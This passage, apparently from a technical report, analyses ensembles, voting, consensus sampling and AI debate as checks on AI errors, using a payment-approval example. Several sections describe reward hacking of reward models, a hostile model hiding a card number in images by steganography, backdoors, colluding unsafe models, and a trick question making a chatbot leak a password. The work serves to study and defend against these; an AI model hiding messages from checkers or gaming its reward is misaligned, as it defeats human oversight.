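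Counting such cases gives a minimum rate of shared error. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, which corrected for some models' tendency to say yes, the method exposed 30% to 78% of the false statements that two models both accepted, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models are consistently wrong, such as when both say that a thief's account belongs to the supplier and deny that it belongs to anyone else. A low count is therefore only weak evidence that the models rarely share errors, but a rising count is a good reason to repeat the full test on newly graded payments.

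## Using disagreement within an ensemble as a warning

When one payment model blocks an invoice that the other two approve, the disagreement suggests that their training did not determine how to judge this kind of invoice. A majority vote would ignore this warning and approve the invoice, but the system can instead act more cautiously or ask a person. Researchers have used disagreement this way with image classifiers, the scoring models that guide the training of language models, and systems that learn by imitating a person.

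### Deep ensembles

A neural network starts training with random parameters. Many parameter settings fit the training data about equally well, and the random start helps determine which one the network ends up with. Networks with different starts therefore tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data, but may disagree on others.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) turned this into a simple method. They train the same network several times (five by default) on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Each network gives a probability for every possible answer, and the ensemble averages them. Results got worse when they gave each network its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

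The average of an ensemble's predictions does not show whether its members disagree. Suppose four networks estimate the probability that a payment is bad. If all four give 50%, every network rates the payment as ambiguous. If two give 98% and two give 2%, the average is still 50%, but the networks have learned conflicting rules, and more training examples of this kind could resolve the conflict. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure disagreement using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They add up each network's divergence from the average, which gives zero in the first case and about 3.4 bits in the second.

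Researchers tested ensembles on unfamiliar inputs by training networks on handwritten digits and then showing them letters. A good system should be unsure about every letter. As the researchers added networks, uncertainty about letters rose much faster with the ensemble than with a less computationally demanding method, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. They also tested both methods on a mix of digits and letters, counting only high-confidence answers. The ensemble was wrong much less often than the single network, which still made many errors. A system could therefore answer when the ensemble is confident and pass other cases to a person.

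The ensemble agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1. Disagreement does not flag an unfamiliar input that resembles a familiar one, such as a forged invoice made to look genuine.

Training a large language model five times is very expensive. A cheaper option is late branching, in which several copies of a partly trained model continue training on differently ordered data. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) examines this option and distinguishes the part of a model's lack of knowledge that shows up as disagreement from the part that does not. The share that shows up grows with scale, so disagreement should become a more complete warning as models get larger.

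Another option is to use small models as stand-ins. In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026), models with one billion parameters helped detect false statements by a model with eight billion. The small models had to learn from different views of the data, because otherwise their disagreement fell to about zero.

### Ensembles of reward models

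Developers often train language models using a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. The language model's training favours responses with high scores, including those that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that exploits one of them should get a lower score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. In this invented example, λ is 0.5:

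| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 8, 8, 8, 8, 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Response B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean favours response A, and the two cautious rules favour B.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judgement, so that they would know the true quality of each response. This model labelled the data for much smaller reward models, which they combined in groups of five. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree about that much. In one test, best-of-n sampling, they generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. The two cautious rules for combining scores showed no overoptimisation in this test, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, ensembles improved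 the final result by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and with noisy labels by up to about 75%.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

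Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with preference data from real people. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different base models each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models built on the same base model agreed more often and overrated one another's choices.

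The best ensembles combined different base models. On a summarisation task, summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling with such an ensemble beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on one base model and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model used as a judge found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

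Even the more varied ensembles missed some problems. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers used a list format. After training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, and a model trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which leave less to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push responses far from the reward models' training data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

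The two studies probably reached different results partly because they used different standards of truth. Coste and colleagues used another reward model, and small reward models may learn its preferences more easily than people's. Eisenstein and colleagues' results are the better guide to deployment. They also matter for the payments, because a thief who keeps adjusting an invoice until one gets through is searching much as best-of-n sampling does, and the search ends at an error that the models share.

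In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues proved that when developers average n reward models drawn independently from the same training process, the effect of the models' individual errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models. Any error the models share remains however many are added, and the language model ends up as if it had trained on the true reward plus that error. This fits the finding stated in the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

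Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three scoring rules are limits or approximations of one formula. For k members with scores rᵢ, it is:

−β × log((1/k) × Σ exp(−rᵢ/β))

Here β sets the degree of caution and is unrelated to the co-failure rate. The formula gives the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. For values in between, the result is close to that of the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For response A, β = 1 gives 4.6, near the variance rule's 5. With λ = 2, the variance rule gives −1, which makes no sense because it is lower than any member's score, while the formula with the matching β of 0.25 gives 3.4. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, with λ set by the formula, but a variance estimated from five members typically has an error of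 about 71%.

The choice of method seems to matter less than the choice of base model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found none consistently best. Model size and the starting model had the largest effects, and methods that leave the base model unchanged did much better when it had already been trained to score responses. The paper did not test training a language model against the scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) did train agents, and found that discounting rewards wherever the ensemble or the human raters disagreed reduced reward hacking by 93.6%. But this result comes from simple grid worlds, where ensemble members have far fewer ways to make the same mistake than they do with language.

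### Consensus imitation

An imitation learner watches a person and tries to act as that person would. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents one that asks the person for help whenever its leading theories about the person disagree, and proves a guarantee about the learner's behaviour.

Suppose the learner imitates the clerk who approves payments. It starts with a list of candidate models of the clerk, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities whenever it sees the clerk decide. It then keeps only the most probable models. A model stays if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it, so a smaller α keeps more models.

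The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. If three models put the chance that the clerk would approve a payment at 80%, 90% and 95%, they put the chance of blocking it at 20%, 10% and 5%. The learner therefore approves with probability 80%, blocks with probability 5%, and asks the clerk with the remaining 15%. Consensus sampling applies a similar rule to whole texts.

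If one of the leading models is exactly right about the clerk, the learner acting on its own is never more likely to take an action than the clerk would be. Asking adds a little to an action's total probability, because the clerk then chooses and may take that action. If the learner asks with probability q, the total probability of any action is at most (1 + q) times the clerk's own. In the example, an action that the clerk takes 1% of the time would have a probability of at most 1.15%. The (1 + q) factors multiply over thousands of payments, so the learner must also ask less and less often.

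Cohen and colleagues proved that the correct model stays in the leading group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the model's prior probability. They also proved that the sum of q³ over all time has a finite expected value, so requests for help become rarer, though they may never stop. So if a disaster would be extremely unlikely with the clerk in charge throughout, it stays unlikely over a given period with the learner in charge. Earlier theory covered only environments that restart after a failure, so it didn't apply to a firm's bank account.

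In the paper's simulation, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three demanding clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The learner had 531,441 candidate models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. In most steps, no client needed anything. This result is much better than the theorem guarantees. If all the candidates start out equally probable, the theorem only limits the sum of q³ to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum could never exceed 32,768 over that many steps anyway.

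The guarantee requires the correct model to be among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues call this requirement one of the main weaknesses of their results and accept that it is often unrealistic, since no program will match a person exactly. They hope a close approximation would be enough, but have not proved it. Choosing α is also difficult, because it should be well below w, whose value is unknown.

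In an online debate with Cohen, a critic doubted that the guarantee would hold in a practical system. The critic worried about candidates that predict well for a long time and then deliberately cause harm. If every candidate is only approximately right, a harmless one may miss some quirk of the person and drop out of the leading group, and the remaining harmful ones could then agree on a bad action. Cohen replied that the theorem covers all time, not just a single moment, and that the harmless model only has to avoid falling far behind. But this depends on having a correct model, or at least one that stays near the top, and the critic pointed out that imperfect models can keep overtaking one another.

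They also disagreed about how much compute the method needs. Cohen argued that any learner has to consider many candidates to find a good one, and this one merely keeps the next-best ones. The critic answered that deep learning adjusts a single network, so it has no other candidates to keep. Training 100 networks separately would take 100 times as much compute, and they might all develop the same flaw. Cohen held that the method reduces the safety problem to extracting diverse models from a neural network, which may be solvable. Until someone solves it, a practical version is essentially a deep ensemble that asks for help. It may work well, but the theorem does not apply to it.

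Requests for help can also come at a bad time. The critic imagined a self-driving car that asks for help in the middle of an emergency, when the person is not paying attention. Cohen suggested predicting such requests a few steps ahead and accepting some false alarms. Payments mostly avoid this problem because they can wait for the clerk.

### Setting the threshold

If the models return only "approve" or "block", sending every split vote to the clerk amounts to a single veto. If each model instead gives a probability that the payment is bad, the firm can measure the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities and decide how large a gap needs a check.

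Take the earlier example with skilful forgeries, scaled up to 10 million payments, of which 10,000 are bad. The majority wrongly approves about 51 of them. Suppose that each of these costs the firm $20,000, that a check costs $5, and that the clerk catches every bad payment he sees. The first and last rows follow from the earlier error rates, and the counts in the other rows are invented:

| Gap that triggers a check | Extra good payments checked | Bad payments still made | Cost of checks | Losses | Total |
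|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51 | $0 | $1.02 million | $1.02 million |
| Above 0.9 | 10,000 | 40 | $0.05 million | $0.80 million | $0.85 million |
| Above 0.7 | 40,000 | 25 | $0.20 million | $0.50 million | $0.70 million |
| Above 0.5 | 150,000 | 18 | $0.75 million | $0.36 million | $1.11 million |
| Any split verdict | 576,000 | 13 | $2.88 million | $0.26 million | $3.14 million |

The best of these thresholds is 0.7. Lowering it to 0.5 would add $550,000 in checking costs to prevent $140,000 in losses. A full veto breaks even only when each bad payment costs $75,000, while a well-chosen threshold breaks even at a much smaller loss.

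Researchers often fix the false alarm rate instead. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), language model judges rated responses from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking, and the alarm threshold was set to give 5% false alarms on separate validation data. Each judge needed its own threshold in each environment, because judges used different parts of the scale. The payment firm should likewise set its threshold using payments that its models did not train on, and set it again whenever it replaces a model. But a 5% false alarm rate would mean about 500,000 unnecessary checks costing $2.5 million, more than the firm would lose with no checks. When bad cases are this rare, the threshold should be based on the costs of false alarms and missed cases.

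Every threshold in the table lets through at least 13 bad payments, because all three models approve them. The clerk could check a random 1% of the payments that all three models approved, but this would cost about $470,000 and find, on average, 0.13 bad payments. It would be better to spend the money on telephoning the supplier before any large payment.

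## Combining several models' outputs and deciding when to give none

Verdicts of "approve" or "block" are easy to count, but longer answers are not. If the firm also has three models write to a supplier to explain a late payment, they will produce three different letters, with no matching answers to count as votes. Even short answers can be hard to count, because "$5M" and "$5,000,000" mean the same thing but do not match as text.

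One remedy is to group answers by meaning. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A program groups answers whose embeddings are similar enough and selects the largest group. A language model then picks the best answer from that group.

The count now depends on which texts the embedding places close together. Two letters that differ by one digit of an account number are almost identical, so they will probably be grouped together, even though one gives a thief's account number. A single language model then chooses between them, without any vote on the differing digit. The firm should extract account numbers and amounts from the letters and compare those exactly.

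### What voting and checking layers do in tests

Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, avoided the problem of free text by using only questions with one correct answer. They asked many copies of one model the same question and gave an answer only if at least k copies agreed on it. They measured accuracy (the share of all questions that the ensemble answers correctly), yield (the share it answers at all) and trust (the share of its answers that are right). Raising k only removes answers, so it can improve trust but never accuracy or yield.

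With 50 copies of Llama 3 70B, strict thresholds raised trust from 61% to 88% on multiplication and from 48% to 65% on longer sums. The smaller Llama 3 8B then extracted three findings from 500 reports on heart surgery patients:

| Finding | One model right | Vote right | Trust with a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping capacity of the left ventricle | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| Narrowing of the mitral valve | 85% | 89% | 94% |
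| Leaking of the mitral valve | 70% | 74% | 93% |

Voting alone added at most four percentage points, and most of the benefit came from withholding answers. Withholding works when wrong answers vary. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues distinguish questions that a model answers differently each time from questions on which it keeps giving the same wrong answer. An agreement threshold filters out the first kind but can make results worse on the second.

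Suppose five copies of a model answer a yes-or-no question that independently misleads each copy 60% of the time. If three must agree, the ensemble is wrong 68% of the time and right 32%. If all five must agree, it is wrong 7.8% of the time, right 1.0%, and otherwise gives no answer. Requiring unanimity therefore lowers the share of given answers that are right from 32% to 12%. The same can happen with the payment models, because a skilful forgery is the kind of question that misleads most copies, and with only two possible verdicts, all the models that err give the same wrong one.

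Different models might be harder to deceive all at once than copies of one model. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested this with four ensembles of three models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. In one condition, the models saw only the question. In another, they also saw a clinician's explanation supporting the correct answer, with one distracting or partly conflicting sentence added. The table gives the results for three of the ensembles, including how often all three members chose the same wrong option:

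| Members | Right, question only | Same wrong option | Right, conflicting evidence | Same wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized models from three developers | 86.5% | 4.5% | 95.5% | 2.0% |
| Large models from three developers | 85.5% | 7.0% | 95.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 in three sizes | 80.0% | 7.5% | 94.0% | 1.5% |

With conflicting evidence, the mid-sized ensemble got nine of the 200 questions wrong. Its members all agreed on four of those wrong answers, so requiring unanimity would not have prevented them. Averaged over all four ensembles and three conditions, voting was slightly less accurate than the best member and produced slightly more errors that could seriously harm a patient.

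The added sentence was a mild test, because the rest of the evidence still pointed to the correct answer, but across the 34 models it raised the rate of potentially harmful errors by a third, from 2.6% to 3.5%. Accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 92.5%. Good evidence helped far more than voting did. The clinician's explanation without the extra sentence raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1%. The clinician knew the correct answers, so this is an upper limit on what better evidence could achieve.

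InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, a benchmark from November 2026, covered six layers that developers add to catch a language model's mistakes. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not recover accuracy. Fixed checks written as ordinary code did better than paid models, and the quality of the initial data extraction limited how many usable records came out at the end. InfoQ recommends replacing generated answers with fixed lookups and tracking yield rather than raw accuracy. For the payment firm, that favours looking up a supplier's account number over asking three models to vote on it.

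### Two designs that promise exponentially falling error

Some researchers claim far larger benefits for their designs than these tests found. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol describe a system in which one model writes a response and n checkers, all copies of one model, judge it. If at least k checkers approve, the system outputs the response. Otherwise, the first model writes new responses until one is approved. This suits free text because the checkers don't have to produce matching answers.

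In one of their two tasks, a customer service chatbot had to keep a password secret. A trick question got it to leak the password in 11 of 50 responses, or 22%. Each checker approved 95.3% of the good responses and 18.4% of the leaks. If a is the approval rate for a kind of response, the probability that it passes is:

Σ C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i checkers approve. With six checkers and three approvals required, a leak passes 8.0% of the time, and a good response almost always passes. Leaks would then make up 2.2% of released responses. With more checkers and a higher threshold, the predicted failure rate falls tenfold for each fixed increase in cost. Watts and Sokol extrapolate this trend to one failure in a trillion at 41 times the cost of an unchecked response.

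The formula uses the same value of a for every leak, so it treats the checks as independent. Repeated runs of one model on one response may well vary independently, but some leaks are better disguised than others, so if one checker approves a leak, the others are more likely to approve it too, as in the Eckhardt and Lee model.

Suppose that 1% of leaks look as acceptable as good responses, so each checker approves them 95.3% of the time, and that checkers approve the other leaks 17.6% of the time. The average is still 18.4%. But the well-disguised leaks now pass as often as good responses, whatever n and k are. The failure rate can never fall below:

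0.22 × 0.01 / (0.22 × 0.01 + 0.78) ≈ 0.28%

That is about one in 360, compared with the promised one in a trillion.

Watts and Sokol recognise the problem and offer a second estimate that gives every sampled response its own approval rate. Under this estimate, reducing failures to one in a trillion takes 160 times the resources of an unchecked response, up from 41. But the estimate can only account for leaks that appear in the sample, and a sample of 11 has a 90% chance of containing no well-disguised ones. Their proof also requires the response that checkers approve most often to be safe, and they accept that this can't be guaranteed when there are so many possible responses. If that response is unsafe, it crowds out all the others by the same mathematics.

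In the paper's experiments, the method reduced leaks from 22% to 3.2%. In the other task, where a user pressed a model to accept a wrong answer to a maths problem, wrong answers fell from 62% to 15.6%. These reductions are useful, but the remaining failure rates are far above one in a trillion. The paper reports using six checkers and requiring four approvals. For those settings, its first formula predicts failure rates of 0.35% and 3.7%. The published predictions of 2.2% and 15.5% instead match a threshold of three approvals, so anyone copying the design would need to recalculate.

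The Six Sigma Agent is named after a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. It splits a job into small steps and has five models do each one. If no answer gets at least 60% of the votes, the system collects more answers, up to 13 in total. Patel and colleagues report that the system makes 3.4 errors per million steps using models that are each wrong 5% of the time.

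The paper assumes that the models' errors are independent. Its first theorem relies on this assumption to treat the number of wrong answers as a binomial count, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The formula gives an error rate of 0.116% for five models and about 1.0 per million for 13. The published figure of 3.4 per million is therefore the target, and the formula's result is below it. An appendix explains that the error rates are calculated directly from the binomial formula, so they are predictions and do not confirm the theory.

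Such a rate would be hard to measure. Even with no failures, it would take about 880,000 steps to be 95% sure that the error rate was below 3.4 per million. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* makes the same general point, that plain sampling needs a prohibitive number of runs to measure very rare failures. It also finds that language models' failures follow strong systematic patterns, which is evidence against a theory that treats them as independent random events.

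Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors. In their model, all the voters share one fate in a proportion ρ of cases and err independently in the rest:

system error = (1 − ρ) × independent error + ρ × p

They put ρ at about 0.08 for models from different families. With p = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than 1,000 times the promised rate. Adding voters cannot reduce this term. The result does not depend much on the all-or-nothing pattern. If the difficulty of steps varies smoothly, following a beta distribution with the same average error and correlation, 13 voters make about 1,900 errors per million. A correlation of 0.39, which Kohli measured among models mostly from different companies, would give about 19,500 errors per million under the all-or-nothing pattern.

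The paper nevertheless says that the design tolerates a correlation of 0.99. Because of an algebra mistake, this figure is the share of cases that must be independent, not the share that may be correlated. With 13 voters, the correct limit on correlation is about 0.00005.

The rule for collecting more answers causes a further problem, even if all errors are independent. On a yes-or-no step, voting ends immediately if at least four of the five votes are wrong. This happens about 30 times per million, already nine times the target. The algorithm as written also stops when an answer gets three of the five votes, which brings the rate of wrong results back to 1,160 per million.

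### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proves a limit on risk without assuming independent errors. It mainly addresses harm that nobody can see in the output. A hostile model could hide a stolen card number in an ordinary-looking picture (steganography) or plant a security flaw in a long program. Some of these hidden messages provably cannot be detected by any checker that only reads the output.

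The models' probabilities can still reveal the message. A language model generates text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in a text gives the probability that the model would write the whole text. A hostile model gives its own coded output a much higher probability than ordinary models do. Consensus sampling therefore favours outputs that several models could plausibly have produced.

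The designer has n models, chooses a number s that are assumed to be safe, without knowing which ones, and sets a maximum number of attempts R. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Pick one of the n models at random and have it produce an output, y.
2. Compute the probability that each model gives to y, and sort these from smallest to largest.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all n. Release y with a probability equal to this ratio.
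4. If y is not released, discard it and start again from step 1.
5. After R failed attempts, abstain.

The ratio never exceeds 1. It is close to 1 when the models agree about y, and close to 0 when only a few hostile models would be likely to write it.

Suppose that three models can write only three letters: two harmless ones, a and b, and an unsafe one, u. The first model writes them with probabilities 0.599, 0.400 and 0.001, the second with 0.500, 0.499 and 0.001, and the third, which is hostile, with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Picking a model at random and sending its letter would send u 27% of the time. With s = 2, a single attempt works out like this:

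| Letter | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of release if drawn | Chance of being drawn and released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.300 | 0.400 | 75% | 30.0% |
| b | 0.250 | 0.333 | 75% | 25.0% |
| u | 0.001 | 0.267 | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The hostile model often proposes u, but the other two give it such a low probability that the system almost always discards it. One attempt releases something with probability 0.300 + 0.250 + 0.001 = 0.551. Kalai and colleagues call this total Z. All R attempts fail with probability:

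(1 − Z)ᴿ

With R = 3, the system abstains 0.449³ ≈ 9.1% of the time. When it releases a letter, the letter is u with probability 0.001/0.551 ≈ 0.18%, so it releases u about 0.17% of the time overall.

#### Why the risk is limited

The proof follows the last column of the table. The chance of drawing y in an attempt is the average of all n probabilities. Multiplying it by the chance of release cancels that average, leaving the average of the s smallest probabilities.

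Now compare this with the s safest models, meaning those with the lowest total probability of producing anything unsafe. For any single output, the average of the s smallest probabilities cannot exceed the average over those particular s models. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs shows that one attempt releases something unsafe with a probability no greater than the average risk of the s safest models. With R attempts, the probability is at most R times as large:

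risk of the system ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

In the example, the two safest models each have a risk of 0.1%, so the limit is 0.3%, and the actual risk is 0.17%. The proof does not depend on what "unsafe" means, so it holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs at once. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other method can reduce both abstention and the worst-case ratio of its risk to the safe models' risk.

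Allowing more attempts reduces abstention but can increase risk. With one attempt, the example system abstains 45% of the time and sends u 0.10% of the time. With ten, it abstains 0.03% of the time and sends u 0.18% of the time. The risk stops growing after ten attempts because the models agree often enough that the first few attempts settle most cases.

Correlated errors can still break the assumption that s models are safe on the request. If the second model behaves like the hostile one and the designer keeps s = 2, the system sends u 62% of the time, compared with 53% if it picked a model at random. Setting s = 1 lowers that rate to 0.24%, because one safe model is then enough, but the system abstains 51% of the time. A hostile model can also force abstention when s = 1 by giving a very low probability to everything the others would write. No setting of s helps if all the models are unsafe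 on a request.

An attacker trying to defeat consensus sampling with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) would have to plant the same backdoor in more than n − s models. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to protect less against prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, because these prompts often work on many models at once.

Consensus sampling also does not make good models better. If each of the three payment models wrongly approves a bad payment 1% of the time, consensus sampling approves it 1% of the time, whereas a majority vote would approve it 0.03% of the time if the models' errors were independent. The payment firm should keep voting on verdicts and consider consensus sampling only for the letters.

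#### How often the models overlap

The system is useful only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues measure this overlap by adding up the smallest probability that any safe model gives to each output. For the two safe models in the example, the overlap is 0.500 + 0.400 + 0.001 = 0.901. If a majority of the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap divided by s. This guarantees an abstention rate of at most 17% here, and the actual rate is 9%.

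Models can overlap very little on long texts. Suppose two harmless models choose between two equally good wordings, and one picks the first wording 60% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap on a single choice is 80%. Over 100 such choices it falls to about 4%, and over 1,000 to less than one in a billion, so the system would almost always abstain. Real models may overlap more, because a good model tends to continue a text in the style in which it began. But in earlier experiments, Vyas, Kakade and Barak found little overlap even between models trained in the same way.

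Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase it. The simplest is to restrict the output to something like a chemical formula or a yes-or-no answer. Another is to have a small model, which is unlikely to hide anything, write the text using short hints from large models. A designer can also multiply every chance of release by a constant, capping the result at 1. This greatly reduces abstention but raises the limit on risk by the same factor.

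#### The image experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on pictures from the open model Janus-Pro-7B, using 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the model. The third used the same model to hide an invented 20-digit card number in each picture, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of its pictures. With s = 2, the results were:

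| Method | Abstained | Released a picture with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Random source | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

The test was easy because both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the hostile source gave its own picture a probability of one and every other picture zero. Under those conditions Z is 0.5, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The results are consistent with these rates, allowing for the small sample of 30 prompts, which also leaves a 95% interval of 0 to 12% for the rate of hidden numbers. The experiment shows that the algorithm works as designed on real image probabilities, but it did not test whether different companies' models overlap enough to use it.

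#### Repeated use and access to probabilities

The guarantee covers one request at a time. Kalai and colleagues prove that a hostile minority can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response, or two bits when R = 3. A 20-digit card number takes 67 bits, so it cannot leak in one response, but the limit does not rule out leaking it over 34 responses. Other risks add up in the same way. The method also does not address harm that arises only from a series of individually harmless outputs.

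The system must also be able to compute the probability that each model assigns to any text, which many commercial services do not allow. The proof assumes that these probabilities match how the models really behave, so a figure reported by a company is not enough. If the hostile model in the example writes u 80% of the time but its reported probability is 0.001, all three reported values are the same, the ratio is 1, and the system releases u every time it is drawn. The payment firm would have to run the models on computers it controls, or at least trust whoever computes the probabilities.

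### A successor that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which removes abstention. The first R attempts are the same, but the system stores the outputs it rejects. If all R attempts fail, it keeps up to s of the rejected outputs that had the highest chance of release. For each of these, it adds up the n − s largest probabilities the models gave it, then releases the output with the highest sum.

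This adds a term to the limit on risk:

R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ(U)

Here ρ(U) is the probability that the forced answer is unsafe. The paper treats the second term as negligible because (1 − Z)ᴿ shrinks as R grows. The term is negligible if the models overlap well, but then the original method rarely abstains either. If Z is one in a billion, a million attempts will almost always all fail, so nearly every answer will be forced.

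In the three-letter example, the original method abstains 9.1% of the time, usually after discarding u at least once. If at least two of the three rejected letters are u, the new method keeps at least one u among its two letters. That u then wins the final comparison, because the hostile model's 0.8 is the largest probability any model gives to any letter. The new system therefore sends u about 6% of the time, or 7% if it counts repeated letters only once, compared with 0.17% for the original. Its final step favours outputs that a few models strongly prefer, which the original algorithm was designed to avoid.

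The paper reports much better safety for the new method in simulations, where it built the safe models' probabilities from real ones and altered them to create unsafe models. But its "safe rate" is the share of all requests that end with a response from a safe model, so an abstention counts against safety. Subtracting gives the share of responses that came from unsafe models:

| Condition | Method | From safe models | Abstained | From unsafe models |
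|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Original | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Half the models unsafe | Original | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Half the models unsafe | Reliable | 81.5% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The new method gives many more useful answers, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. But it also returns more responses from unsafe models in all three conditions, and about twice as many in two of them. Which method is better depends on what happens after a method abstains.

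The paper adds three variants. After R failed attempts, the first tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or force an answer. The second waits for feedback, and if someone finds that a response was unsafe, it excludes the model that gave that response the highest probability from similar tasks. This picked out an unsafe model about 90% of the time in the simulations, but it needs someone who can recognise an unsafe response, which is hard if the harm is hidden. The third has each model score the outputs where a service does not provide probabilities. The proof no longer applies to this variant, because a score does not measure how often a model would produce the output.

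Each abstention on a supplier letter costs $5 of the clerk's time. Over 1,000 letters like those in the example, the original method would send about 91 to the clerk, at a cost of about $450, and let through about two unsafe ones. The new method would save the $450 but let through about 59 unsafe letters. Forcing an answer is therefore worthwhile only if an unsafe letter costs the firm less than about $8.

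## Having AI agents debate and review one another's work

So far, none of the three payment models has had access to the others' answers. In practice, firms often give one AI system's output to another to check. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI. The survey found that 56% had made a major decision based on AI output that later turned out to be wrong or misleading, and 26% reported financial losses. Some now use one AI to check the facts in another's output.

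AI agents can debate and review one another's work in several ways. In a debate, two agents argue for opposing answers, and a judge (a person or another model) picks the winner. In a discussion, several agents read one another's answers and revise their own, usually until they agree. In a review, one agent looks for mistakes in another's finished work. Many papers use "multi-agent debate" for discussions that have no judge, so a reader comparing results has to check which arrangement each study used.

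### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents state their answers and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. After training, an agent can answer questions without a debate.

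The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If one agent says that an invoice is genuine, the other only has to find one flaw, such as an account number that changed last week. If the first agent replies that the supplier confirmed the change by telephone, the second can ask for the call record. The judge only has to consider this one argument, which ends at a record that is easy to check, rather than every argument about the invoice.

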